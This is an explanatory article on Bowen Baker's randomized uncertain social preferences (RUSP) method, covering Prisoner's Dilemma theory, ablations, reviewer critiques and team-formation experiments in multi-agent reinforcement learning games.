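# Bowen Baker's randomized uncertain social preferences and emergent reciprocity

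## Social dilemmas and how the training method works

Randomized uncertain social preferences (RUSP) is a method for training groups of artificial agents whose interests partly conflict. Bowen Baker of OpenAI introduced it in a 2020 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*. During training, the agents share one another's rewards in random proportions, which they can observe only noisily. When Baker later tests them as purely selfish players, they often return cooperation, punish defection and form stable pairs. Agents trained as selfish players from the start generally fail to cooperate in the same games.

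Baker wanted agents that cooperate selectively. Baker argues that agents trained to always cooperate, though simpler to produce, would be unprepared for a world that contains uncooperative people and programs. If an agent has met only cooperation in training, nobody can guarantee what it will do when a partner defects.

The agents learn by reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent receives an observation, picks an action and collects a numerical reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions with better results become more likely. The agent's policy, the rule that turns past observations into its next action, is a neural network with memory. In self-play, the other players are copies of the same policy, so their behavior changes as fast as the agent's.

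### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, or fears being exploited, though all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Baker uses these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | −2 |
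| **Agent defects** | 4 | 0 |

In Baker's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gets 4 points instead of 2 by defecting on a cooperator, a motive called greed. It gets 0 instead of −2 by defecting on a defector, a motive called fear. Because both gains are 2 points, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 4, whatever the partner does. The related game Chicken has only the greed motive, and Stag Hunt has only the fear motive.

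In a single round, then, a selfish player defects. In a repeated game, cooperating can be the better choice because a partner can respond to earlier moves. Suppose the partner plays "grim trigger", cooperating until the agent defects once and then defecting forever. Let γ be the probability that another round follows the current one. An agent that always cooperates expects 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + …, or 2/(1 − γ). An agent that defects at once gets 4 and then nothing. Cooperation is at least as good when 2/(1 − γ) ≥ 4, or γ ≥ 0.5. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the general threshold as (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the lone defector's payoff, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection.

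Baker's training episodes end after each round with probability 0.1, so γ is 0.9 and an episode lasts ten rounds on average. At that value steady cooperation is worth 20 points against grim trigger and immediate defection is worth 4. Even the milder tit-for-tat, which merely copies the partner's last move, is enough to deter defection here. Its threshold is (T − R)/(R − S), with S the lone cooperator's payoff, and for these payoffs that is 0.5 again. (With the more common textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Garrido-Merchán finds that tit-for-tat needs 2/3.)

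The random ending is important to the theory because if both players knew the game would last exactly ten rounds, they would have no reason to cooperate in the tenth, hence none in the ninth, and so on back to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains this backward induction and notes that a continuation probability is mathematically almost the same as a discount on later payoffs.

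### Why selfish learners defect anyway

Mutual cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium too. The folk theorem of repeated games holds, roughly, that when players are patient enough, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player more than the minimum the others can force on it. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a machine learning policy without memory can sustain only mutual defection, while one bit of memory is enough for grim trigger or tit-for-tat. Baker's agents have far more memory and can represent a cooperative strategy. They would do better if they shared one, but ordinary selfish training usually fails to find it.

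Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, show one way this happens. Each of their simulated players has two adjustable numbers: the chance that it cooperates after its partner cooperated, and the chance that it cooperates after its partner defected. The difference between them, r, measures how strongly the player responds to its partner. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, then cooperating a little more often benefits the player only when its partner's r exceeds c/b. That ratio is 1/2 in their main simulations, the same as in Baker's game, where c is 2 and b is 4. Among strategies drawn at random, only one in eight responds that strongly. Learners therefore do better in the short term by cooperating less, which in turn makes them partners with whom others do better by cooperating less.

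When all 2,500 players in the simulation learned at the same rate, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied widely, it reached a forgiving form of tit-for-tat, because slow learners were still reciprocating by the time the others had stopped forgiving defection. The players were selfish in both cases, so selfishness alone does not determine the outcome.

The same failure appears with neural networks. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents with memory on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that met only other learning agents ended up in mutual defection, whereas agents that also met many fixed strategies during training learned to cooperate.

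Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved an exception in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Q-learning is an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of each action in each situation. If those estimates start high enough, two copies of a selfish learner can move from constant defection to a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates after any round in which both players made the same choice and defects otherwise. The result requires γ to exceed (T − R)/(R − P), so it does not apply to Baker's game, where that fraction equals 1 and γ, a continuation probability, cannot exceed 1. Pavlov punishes a defection with a single round of mutual defection, and with Baker's payoffs the defector loses in that round exactly the 2 points it gained in the previous one.

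### The procedure

RUSP changes the agents' rewards and what they know, but not the rules of the game. For each training episode, the environment does the following.

1. It splits the agents into groups, choosing uniformly among the integer partitions of their number, that is, the ways to write the number as a sum of group sizes. Two agents have two partitions (one pair, or two singletons); five agents have seven.
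2. Within each group it draws a number from the uniform distribution U[0,1] for each agent's weight on every member, itself included. Weights between groups are zero.
3. It divides each agent's row of weights by the row's sum. The result is the reward transformation matrix T, in which the entry T_ij is the weight that agent i's reward puts on agent j's payoff.
4. As play proceeds, it pays each agent the weighted sum of everybody's payoffs, using that agent's row. If r_j is agent j's payoff in the original game, agent i receives Σ_j T_ij r_j.
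5. For every agent k and every entry T_ij, it draws a separate noise level from U[0, σmax]. The uncertainty limit σmax is a setting that Baker varies between experiments.
6. It gives agent k a noisy copy of the matrix, in which each entry comes from a normal distribution centered on the true value and spread according to the noise level. Agent k also receives its own noise levels.

The agents thus have different information about the same relationship and different degrees of confidence in it. Each knows how reliable its own information is, but not how reliable its partner's is. Every agent receives readings for the whole matrix, including relationships between other agents, so a game with n agents has n³ noise levels, or eight for two agents and 125 for five.

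One of the paper's anonymous NeurIPS reviewers (2020) asked whether the noisy rows still sum to one. They don't have to, because the published formula adds noise to the normalized entries without normalizing again. A single noisy entry can also fall below zero or above one.

Baker calls the groups "soft" teams. Team games usually have hard teams, whose members all share the reward equally. On a soft team, an agent may give a teammate's reward a large weight or almost none, and the teammate's weights can differ from its own. The weights are never negative, so no agent is rewarded for another's loss in itself. Baker describes the sampling choices as "rather arbitrary" and kept them the same throughout the main experiments.

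Earlier researchers had also trained agents on shared rewards, but they generally fixed the preferences for a whole population. RUSP redraws the preferences in every episode and gives them to the policy as an input. One policy therefore has to handle the full range of relationships, and an experimenter can set the input at test time to indicate that an agent has no stake in other agents' rewards.

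### Training and selfish evaluation

Baker trains the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected while limiting how much each update can change the policy. The network processes information about each of the other agents separately, pools the results, and passes them through an LSTM, a layer that carries memory from one step to the next. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent observes both players' last actions and the current round number, but not when the episode will end.

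PPO also needs a value function, a second network that predicts future reward, to judge whether actions turned out better than expected. Under RUSP, the same moves can earn very different rewards from one episode to the next, depending on T. Baker therefore gives the value function the true matrix, along with the other agents' noisy readings and noise levels, which makes the learning signal less erratic. Agents still act without seeing the true matrix, because the policy chooses actions without using the value function.

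In most of the experiments, each agent also has a 10 percent chance during training of being replaced by an earlier version of the policy, drawn uniformly from all past versions. This exposes the current policy to partners that behave differently from it. Baker tested separately how much these replacements contribute.

After training, Baker evaluates the agents with selfish preferences. He sets T to the identity matrix, so that each agent's reward is only its own payoff, and sets all noise to zero, which gives the original game. This setting lies within the training distribution. When the partition puts every agent in its own group, each row of T has a single entry, which normalizes to one, so T is the identity matrix. This happens in half of all episodes with two agents, a third with three, and a seventh with five. Zero is the lower end of the noise range U[0, σmax].

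It is, however, at the edge of that range. In the two-player game each agent has four noise levels, and all four fall below a tenth of the limit in only one episode in 10,000. A policy trained with a high σmax therefore has plenty of practice with selfish preferences but very little with low uncertainty about them. Consistent with this, Baker reports that in most environments the agents generally did better when they were given the correct selfish matrix but told that their uncertainty was at its maximum.

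For the Prisoner's Dilemma tests, Baker also fixes the length at exactly ten rounds. Backward induction does not apply, because the policy was trained on games that ended after a random number of rounds and is not told which round is last.

### A two-player example

Reward sharing can make cooperation the better move in a single round, according to a calculation that is not in Baker's paper but follows from its payoffs and sampling rules. Let w be the weight an agent's reward puts on its partner's payoff, and 1 − w the weight on its own. Cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 4, so it changes the agent's reward by 4w − 2(1 − w), or 6w − 2. Cooperation is therefore better in a single round exactly when w exceeds 1/3.

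Suppose the environment has put both agents in one group. Agent 1 gets randomly drawn weights of 0.9 for itself and 0.6 for its partner, which normalize to 0.6 and 0.4. Agent 2 draws 0.8 for both, which normalize to 0.5 each.

| Agent 1 / agent 2 | Original payoffs | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperate / defect | −2, 4 | 0.4 | 1 |
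| Defect / cooperate | 4, −2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Defect / defect | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever agent 2 does, agent 1 earns 0.4 more by cooperating. Agent 2 earns 1 more. In this episode there is no dilemma left.

An agent has a direct reason to cooperate when w exceeds 1/3. If a is the draw for its own payoff and b the draw for its partner's, then w is b/(a + b), which exceeds 1/3 when b is more than half of a. For two uniform draws, the probability of this is 3/4. The agents share a group in only half of the episodes, so an agent has a direct reason to cooperate in 3/8 of all episodes. If the rows are independent, exactly one agent has such a reason in 3/16 of all episodes.

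Other researchers have studied this kind of threshold. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) calculates the largest share of its own reward each player can keep while cooperation still dominates, and finds 3/4 for one two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. By the same measure, Baker's payoffs give 2/3. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) applies a similar measure to games that unfold over many steps. Both papers measure the least sharing that resolves the dilemma, whereas RUSP's random draws fall on both sides of that threshold.

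The line between selfishness and automatic cooperation is also less sharp when the game repeats. If both agents have the same w and both play grim trigger, cooperation holds when γ is at least (2 − 6w)/(4 − 6w). This threshold is 0.5 for selfish agents, about 0.29 when w is 0.2, and zero when w reaches 1/3, so reciprocity is steadily easier to sustain in episodes with higher w.

With noise added, agent 1 may misread its true weight on its partner, which is 0.4, just above the threshold of 1/3. If the noise level for that weight is 0.3, taken as a standard deviation, the reading falls below 1/3 about 41 percent of the time. An agent that trusted a reading of 0.15 would defect and lose 0.4 in every round. Agent 2, with low noise, reads its own weight correctly and cooperates. But agent 1 also receives the noise level, which marks the reading as weak evidence, and it can watch what agent 2 does.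 Since the two weights are either both positive or both zero, repeated cooperation by agent 2 suggests that they share a group. Baker hypothesizes that many episodes of this kind push the agents toward policies that respond to a partner's behavior.

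## Does the method produce reciprocity?

### The uncertainty hypothesis

Baker's reason for expecting reciprocity is an argument about uncertainty, and it has three premises:

1. An agent that cannot tell whether its partner is friend or foe has to react to what the partner does.
2. Selfish learners that all end up defecting never meet the varied partners who would teach them to react.
3. Random preferences, which each agent sees through a different amount of noise, supply that variety.

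To illustrate the value of varied partners, Baker imagines training an agent in a population where half the opponents always defect and half play tit-for-tat. The agent will learn to follow its opponent's lead. With Baker's payoffs and a 0.9 chance of another round, an agent that cooperates first and then copies its opponent averages 9 points against this mixture. One that always defects averages 2, and one that always cooperates averages 0, because it earns 20 with tit-for-tat and loses 20 to the defectors.

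In selfish self-play, once every copy of the policy defects, there is no cooperative partner to follow. Baker's solution starts from a team game in which the environment picks a task at random and rewards the team for completing it. If everyone knows the task, members can do their parts without watching each other, but if only one knows it, the rest must follow that member. Picking a task at random amounts to picking a reward function at random, and RUSP can do that in any game, even one with no hidden task, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent with an unreliable observation of its relationship to its partner is then like a team member who doesn't know the task.

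The idea has a precedent in economics. As Baker notes, David Kreps and three colleagues showed in 1982 that rational players will often cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma of fixed length if they are unsure whether the opponent plays tit-for-tat or likes to cooperate. More recently, Weis and colleagues found that their agents reverted to mutual defection when they knew from the start of an episode who their partner was. But Orzan, Acar and colleagues found in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024) that uncertainty about incentives substantially lowered cooperation among agents that met only rarely.

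### The two-player test

Baker trained agents on the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma in ten independent runs per condition. He first counted how often an agent defected against a copy of itself in the ten-round test. The selfish baseline agents learned to defect constantly. The RUSP agents learned to cooperate, and did so sooner when the uncertainty limit σmax was higher.

An agent that always cooperates would pass this test too, and any defector could exploit it. Baker therefore also matched each agent with an opponent that always defects and with one that always cooperates, and took the difference between the agent's defections against the two. The rules of some well-known strategies determine what they would score over ten rounds:

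| Strategy | Defections against a copy | Against all-defect | Against all-cooperate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pavlov, opening with cooperation | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Grim trigger | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The RUSP agents defected more against the defector than against the cooperator, so they were not simply cooperating with everyone. Baker found that training with some uncertainty was important for keeping this behavior stable.

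The fixed opponents are very simple, though. Each one's first move reveals how it will play throughout, so tit-for-tat and the unforgiving grim trigger get identical scores. The test also contains no accidental defections, so it doesn't show whether Baker's agents can recover from an error, which he notes tit-for-tat players cannot do.

### Equal and unequal sharing

Baker also tested whether it matters that his teams are soft, meaning that teammates share rewards unequally, rather than hard. He drew the weights from a beta distribution instead of the uniform one, fixing one parameter at 1 and varying the other, α, from 1 to 100. The beta distribution is uniform at α = 1. At α = 100, almost every draw is close to 1, so agents in the same group share rewards almost equally.

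For this comparison, Baker called a policy reciprocal if it defected at least one more time against the all-defect opponent than against the all-cooperate one. This criterion is weak because a policy could cooperate with the defector for nine rounds, defect in the tenth, and still qualify.

Softer sharing and higher σmax both brought reciprocity sooner. With hard sharing and no noise, reciprocity never emerged, even by this criterion.

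In a single round, cooperating is the better choice for an agent whose weight on its partner is above 1/3, which helps to explain why. Under hard sharing, that weight is about 1/2 if the agents share a group and 0 if they don't. Without noise, an agent knows which case it is in, so it can cooperate in the first and defect in the second, regardless of what its partner does.

Soft sharing produces the weights in between. For an agent that shares a group with its partner, the probability that the weight falls below 1/3 is (1/2)^(α+1). Baker does not give this formula, but it follows from his distribution. The probability is 1/4 with uniform draws, about 1 in 2,000 at α = 10, and practically zero at α = 100. In these low-weight episodes, reciprocity is still easier to sustain than between fully selfish agents.

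Baker gave his reviewers a similar explanation for the runs where agents learned to cooperate without noise. He suggested that cooperation may spread smoothly from episodes with high sharing, where the reward directly favors it, to episodes with low sharing, where the benefit is less clear. Hard sharing has no intermediate levels for cooperation to spread through. Noise offers another route to cooperation, even with hard teams, because an agent that is unsure whether it has a teammate has reason to watch its partner.

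### Removing parts of the method

To test whether noise helps merely by making training more varied, Baker gave both agents the same noise levels and the same readings, instead of drawing them separately, with σmax at 0.5. The agents never learned to reciprocate and ended up always defecting. The uncertainty hypothesis predicts this result, because a partner with identical readings has no extra information about the relationship, so the agent can't learn anything about it from the partner's moves.

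Baker also tried giving agents separate readings with equal noise levels. These agents learned to cooperate with each other, but they were easier to exploit and often kept cooperating with an opponent that always defected. This may be because an agent in this version never has a better-informed partner. In standard RUSP, an agent with a very noisy reading may have a partner that knows the relationship almost exactly, in which case it has more to gain by following that partner.

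However, the results do not show that unequal information is strictly necessary. Agents trained without noise also have identical information, and with soft sharing they could still become reciprocal, though less reliably. Shared noise therefore seems to be worse than no noise. It may blur the gradual differences in weight that help agents in noise-free training, but Baker did not test that.

Baker's experiments suggest that playing against past versions of the policy adds variety beyond what the random preferences supply. By default, each agent has a 10 percent chance of being a past version, so about 19 percent of two-player episodes include at least one. Baker found that this greatly stabilized reciprocity, and he described it as crucial. A past version no longer learns, so it can go on reciprocating, or defecting, after the current policy has changed. The slow learners in Wolfe and Plotkin's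 simulation had a similar effect. Past versions are probably not enough to produce reciprocity by themselves, since the selfish baseline still defected even though Baker's default settings include them.

### Reputation

Direct reciprocity means treating a partner as that partner has treated you, while indirect reciprocity means treating a partner according to how it has treated others, which requires keeping track of reputations. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) explains that indirect reciprocity can support cooperation even between individuals who are unlikely to meet again, because everyone has a reason to protect a good reputation.

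Baker looked for this behavior by training agents in groups of three. At each step, the environment picked two agents at random to play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and all three saw the moves. Episodes lasted 20 steps on average, so each pair met about seven times. Each agent had a random string of 16 numbers, new in every episode, that let the others recognize it. Baker also had the training algorithm trace the use of memory back over 20 steps instead of five, so that agents could learn to use moves they had seen much earlier.

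In the Hold Out test, Baker replaces one of the three agents with a fixed opponent that either always defects or always cooperates. The agent under test watches this opponent play the remaining agent, then plays the opponent for the first time in the last step. RUSP agents trained with uncertainty matched the opponent's behavior much more often than not. Neither the selfish baseline nor RUSP agents trained without uncertainty learned to do this.

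Since the two have never played each other, the agent can only be using what it observed. But it may not be tracking an individual reputation. When the fixed opponent always defects, the other trained agent will probably start defecting too. The observer then sees defection on both sides, so an agent that copied the prevailing behavior could pass the test.

Baker designed the Prior Rapport test to find out whether agents can tell individuals apart over a longer stretch:

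1. The agent under test, a₁, plays several rounds with another RUSP agent, a₂, so that they can establish cooperation.
2. a₂ plays against a_D, which always defects, while a₁ watches.
3. a₁ plays against both of them.

Ideally, a₁ cooperates with a₂ and defects against a_D. This is hard because a₂ should also defect once a_D has exploited it, so by the third stage a₁ may have seen both defect. It has to remember that a₂ cooperated earlier, or treat a₂'s defection as justified. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built agents that handle this explicitly by estimating from a player's actions how much it values the payoffs of others, whereas Baker's agents have only their general-purpose memory.

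Baker's agents discriminated between partners, but "by no means perfectly". In some runs, a₁ cooperated up to 60 percent more with a₂ than with a_D. Only agents trained with both uncertainty and frequent play against past versions of themselves showed any sign of tracking reputations.

One of the NeurIPS reviewers doubted that Prior Rapport isolates indirect reciprocity, partly because they thought a past-version rate of 50 percent meant that a₁ had just played a₂ in half of the tests. That rate applies only to training, and both agents use the latest policy during testing. But the test does mix direct and indirect reciprocity. a₁ has played a₂ before and can cooperate with it based on that experience alone. Only its first move against a_D has to depend on what it saw a_D do to another agent. Even there, an agent that cooperated with old partners and defected against all strangers would do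 well. The Hold Out results are evidence against this simple rule, because in that test the agents usually cooperated with a stranger that had cooperated with others.

The reviewer also suggested that the boundary between the two kinds of reciprocity may be fuzzy. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, likewise describe them as intertwined, though researchers usually study them separately. A cleaner test could rule out direct reciprocity by never matching the same two players more than once, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did in their simulations of indirect reciprocity.

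Baker later allowed negative weights as well, so that an agent could gain from another's loss. He reports that reputation then emerged "much more stably", which he found unsurprising in hindsight. An agent has more reason to keep track of who has done what when another agent might be an enemy rather than just indifferent. Baker offers this observation as an anecdote to guide later research and gives no figures.

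### Why cooperation survives selfish evaluation

More fundamentally, the same reviewer asked why agents cooperate in the final tests, where both are selfish and know it, if they should have learned during training that selfish partners defect.

Baker replied that in some training episodes both agents are selfish but only one knows it. The other may cooperate in case the two are in the same group. So the agent that knows both are selfish still meets cooperative as well as uncooperative partners, and can learn that cooperation is worth returning.

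The reviewer had suggested a related explanation that fits the method's design well. Since agents never see each other's noise levels, each agent in the selfish evaluation knows its own position but can't tell that its partner is equally certain. In training, the agents are almost never both certain, so the policy has adapted to partners that usually have some doubt. If this is right, the cooperation in the tests depends partly on uncertainty that partners had in training but no longer have.

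Reciprocity could last among selfish players, because it is an equilibrium for them in this game. But Baker did not let his agents keep learning in the selfish game when he tested them, so the experiments do not show whether the agents would keep cooperating or go back to defecting.

Baker remarks that agents generally did better when told their uncertainty was at its maximum, which is consistent with both explanations. These agents had reason to distrust the matrix they received and rely on their partner's behavior instead. Baker does not say which environments showed this effect or give numbers.

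### The single payoff table

Another reviewer objected that Baker had tested the Prisoner's Dilemma with only one set of payoffs. Baker answered that this is standard practice and that he had not selected or tuned the payoffs, which were the first he tried. He thought different payoffs should only change the discount factor at which strategies such as grim trigger become an equilibrium.

Experiments with simpler learners suggest that payoffs matter in more ways than that. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2022) simulated pairs of Q-learners that remember one round. Whether they learned to cooperate depended on all four payoffs, and in particular on the lone cooperator's payoff, which does not appear in the grim-trigger threshold. The learners' cooperation rates also had a correlation above 0.8 with those of people in laboratory experiments.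 Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) surveyed such experiments in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* and found that people are more likely to cooperate when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but that this alone is not enough.

The payoffs also affect what RUSP does during training. The single threshold of 1/3 depends on cooperation lowering the agent's own payoff by the same amount whatever the partner does, as it does in Baker's table. With the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a similar calculation gives two thresholds. Cooperating is the better single-round reply to a defector when the agent's weight on its partner exceeds 1/5, and to a cooperator when the weight exceeds 2/5. Between those values, the agent does best to cooperate with defectors and defect on cooperators, which is the opposite of reciprocity. With Baker's uniform draws, about a fifth of the agents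 that share a group with their partner would fall in this range.

RUSP might work as well with those payoffs, since agents play many rounds and noise hides their exact weights. But changing the payoff table would do more than shift one threshold, and the NeurIPS area chair reasonably wrote that the results provide some evidence for the method but do not thoroughly test its robustness.

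## Team formation and cooperation in larger games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, the environment decides who plays whom. In a larger group, an agent may also have to choose its partner. Baker treats this choice as a social dilemma in its own right. Agents that start out identical must first decide who teams up with whom, which he calls breaking symmetry. Each must then stay with its partner even when another agent offers something better in the short term. Other researchers had addressed such problems by letting agents make contracts about future actions. Baker wanted teams to form without contracts, which are hard to define when cooperation takes a long sequence of actions.

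### Prisoner's Buddy

In Prisoner's Buddy, each agent either chooses another agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. If an agent chooses another that doesn't choose it back, it loses 2 points and the agent it chose gets 1. An agent loses no points by sitting out. Episodes contain ten scored rounds on average, with four unscored steps between rounds in which the agents can try out choices and see what the others choose.

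Baker trained groups of five, in which at most two pairs can form. If Alice pairs with Bob and Carol pairs with Dan, Eve has no partner.

| | Alice | Bob | Carol | Dan | Eve | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve sits out | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Eve chooses Alice, who stays with Bob | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1.4 |
| Alice leaves Bob for Eve | 3 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |

Eve can tempt Alice away from Bob. If Alice switches while Bob still chooses her, she gets 3 points instead of her usual 2, and Bob loses 2. The gain probably lasts only one round, since Bob then has no reason to keep choosing her.

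This temptation is weaker than the one in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Once Eve has chosen Alice, Alice gets 3 whether she switches or stays, assuming payoffs are summed, as Baker's example requires. While Eve sits out, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Two stable pairs are therefore an equilibrium even in a single round, unlike mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Everyone sitting out is also an equilibrium, and selfish learners can reach it more easily. Suppose agent B chooses agent A with probability p. If A chooses B, A gets 2p − 2(1 − p) points on average. If A sits out, it gets p on average, because an agent gets 1 point when another chooses it and it doesn't choose back. Choosing is therefore better only if p exceeds 2/3. Baker does not give this threshold, but it follows from his payoffs. An agent that picks at random among four others chooses any given one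 only a quarter of the time, so selfish beginners have good reason to sit out.

Reward sharing lowers that threshold. If two agents form a group and one of them puts weight w on the other's payoff, that agent benefits from choosing its partner when p exceeds 2/3 − w. With equal sharing the threshold is 1/6, which even a partner that chooses at random would meet. RUSP therefore gives agents practice at forming pairs, which selfish training doesn't.

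Baker's results fit this account. The selfish baseline formed no teams and earned 0. RUSP agents formed pairs that often lasted for nearly the whole episode. But Baker did not add an outsider programmed to try to team up with agents that already had partners, so the pairs may have lasted partly because their members received few tempting offers.

He also reports that higher uncertainty made the teams more stable. One reviewer found this effect unconvincing and asked for a statistical test. Baker agreed to soften his wording, but the published paper includes no such test.

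Another experiment compared training in separate random groups with a version in which every agent put some random weight on every other agent in every episode. Training with separate groups led to more stable teams. Baker had expected this because agents that often practice in small groups might learn to form them when the environment supplies none, but he could not verify this explanation.

Another, simpler explanation could be that agents trained without separate groups are never purely selfish during training, so the selfish evaluation is unfamiliar to them. With separate groups, all five agents are selfish in a seventh of the training episodes, and another seventh contain two pairs and a single agent, the best arrangement in this game.

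### Oasis

Oasis is a three-agent survival game set in the MuJoCo physics simulator. An agent gets 1 point for every step it stays alive and loses 100 when it dies. It starts with 20 health, the maximum, and loses 1 health per step. A food pellet supplies 2.1 to 2.7 health per step, depending on the episode, split equally among agents eating at the same time. An agent can also attack a nearby rival, reducing the rival's health by 5. A dead agent waits at the edge of the area for 100 steps without reward before it returns. Episodes average about 1,000 steps.

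The food can sustain two agents but not three. If all three always split it, each would lose between 0.1 and 0.3 health per step and starve after roughly 70 to 200 steps. Two agents therefore have a reason to drive the third away, and attacking together is faster. If the target eats no food, two attackers can kill a healthy agent in two steps, while one needs four.

Baker describes a dilemma that arises after two players team up to kill a third. Suppose Alice and Bob have killed Eve, but Eve has injured Bob. When Eve returns with full health, Alice could join her against the weakened Bob, but over a longer period Alice may do better with a dependable partner.

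In the published results, RUSP agents earned more and died less often than the selfish baseline, and training with uncertainty improved the results further. The three selfish agents died about equally often, but with σmax up to 1.0, one agent accounted for as many as 90 percent of the deaths in an episode. Baker takes this as a sign that the other two had formed a coalition and mostly kept the third from the food.

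That measure is hard to interpret when there are few deaths, because random deaths also bunch together. If an episode has three deaths and each falls on a random agent, the largest share averages 63 percent. RUSP agents died less often, so having fewer deaths could explain some of the increase. But chance is unlikely to produce 90 percent unless most episodes had only one death.

When Baker assigned two agents to a fixed team against the third, the teammates consistently controlled the food and earned more than RUSP agents did. He concludes that the environment permits better teamwork than the RUSP agents learned.

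Learning was also slow. A thousand training iterations took about 3.8 million episodes, or nearly 4 billion steps at the average episode length. The experiment used eight GPUs and 2,000 CPUs for about half a day. Baker used no past versions of the policy here, although he had found them crucial for reciprocity in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The reviewers' doubts

The submitted version of the Oasis experiment looked weaker. A reviewer noted that mean reward was similar in every training setup and asked in what sense the agents had solved the dilemma. The area chair wrote that total deaths also seemed the same.

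The published paper reports differences in both. It also includes a measure the reviewer had suggested, the entropy of the death distribution, which is highest when all three agents die equally often. Baker does not explain whether longer training, new settings or something else made the differences clearer.

The area chair had warned that asking for better Oasis results could encourage researchers to adjust an experiment until it gives the desired outcome. Because the Oasis results improved after the reviews, they are best read as exploratory, and Baker calls them preliminary.

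Another reviewer saw no real argument that Oasis was a social dilemma. The published paper supports the claim with the story of Alice, Bob and Eve and the observation that selfish agents do worse, but selfish agents could also do worse because the game is hard to learn. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a more direct check in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. They ran regressions to test whether contributing to a shared resource lowers a player's own payoff relative to the group while raising the group's total. Baker reports no comparable analysis for Oasis.

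### Teams that exclude others

No arrangement in Oasis keeps all three agents alive indefinitely, so a successful team of two harms the third by shutting it out. In an ordinary social dilemma, by contrast, everyone does better if everyone cooperates.

If the excluded agent starves after about 20 steps and then waits 100 steps to return, the two teammates earn about 120 points each per cycle and the outsider loses 80. If the agents took turns starving, each would average about 53 points per cycle. The total would be the same, but deaths would be spread evenly, so Baker's team measures could not distinguish this fair arrangement from the selfish agents' failure to cooperate.

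Complete exclusion also wastes food. Two agents at full health together need only 2 health per step, which leaves 0.1 to 0.7 uneaten. With that food, the outsider could survive about 22 to 67 steps per visit instead of 20. The whole group would earn more, even though the team would look less exclusive.

Prisoner's Buddy has a milder version of the same problem. Over ten rounds, two permanent pairs give four agents 20 points each and the fifth nothing. If the agents took turns sitting out, each would get 16. Both arrangements have the same mean reward, but permanent pairs score higher on Baker's measure of team length.

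Agents could still prefer stable teams before an episode starts, when each has a similar chance of ending up on one. An agent left out has less reason to prefer them afterwards. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "collusion" for unwanted cooperation between AI systems, though the term usually means secretive cooperation at others' expense. Baker's agents do not conceal their teams, but the Oasis coalition does harm an outsider.

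Fairer outcomes may reduce the group's total points. In one five-agent game in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), the same two agents reached the exit in every episode and the other three never did, with the worst-off agent losing a point. A change to the agents' preferences, called standing, spread the exits almost evenly, but the group then earned 13.56 of a possible 17 points.

### Harvest and Cleanup

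Baker also tried RUSP in two grid games that other researchers developed. In Harvest, agents collect apples, which grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, so picking too many destroys the supply. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent clears waste from a river, and an agent that cleans has less time to collect apples.

The selfish baseline failed to reach a high collective reward in either game, while RUSP agents did. Baker describes their results as comparable to those of earlier methods, but he did not run a direct comparison because the training algorithms differed.

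Uncertainty about relationships made no important difference in these games. Random reward sharing was enough to produce cooperation, even when the agents knew their relationships exactly. This limits the hypothesis that uncertainty pushes agents toward cooperation. Uncertainty made reciprocity more stable in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, but it is evidently not necessary for cooperation in general.

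One of Baker's reviewers asked what distinguishes the games where uncertainty matters, and Baker does not answer this in the published paper. Perhaps agents that see only part of a map already have to watch what others do. Or they may have learned to clean and to harvest sparingly regardless of how others behave, which would require no reciprocity. Baker did not put agents that always defect into either game, so his results do not distinguish between these possibilities.

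The same reviewer asked whether all agents shared the cleaning or a few did it while others ate. Baker reports only the collective reward, which doesn't show how the work was divided. The question applies to Harvest too. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which agents could temporarily remove one another with a beam. The agents eventually stopped depleting the apples, but by removing competitors rather than learning restraint.

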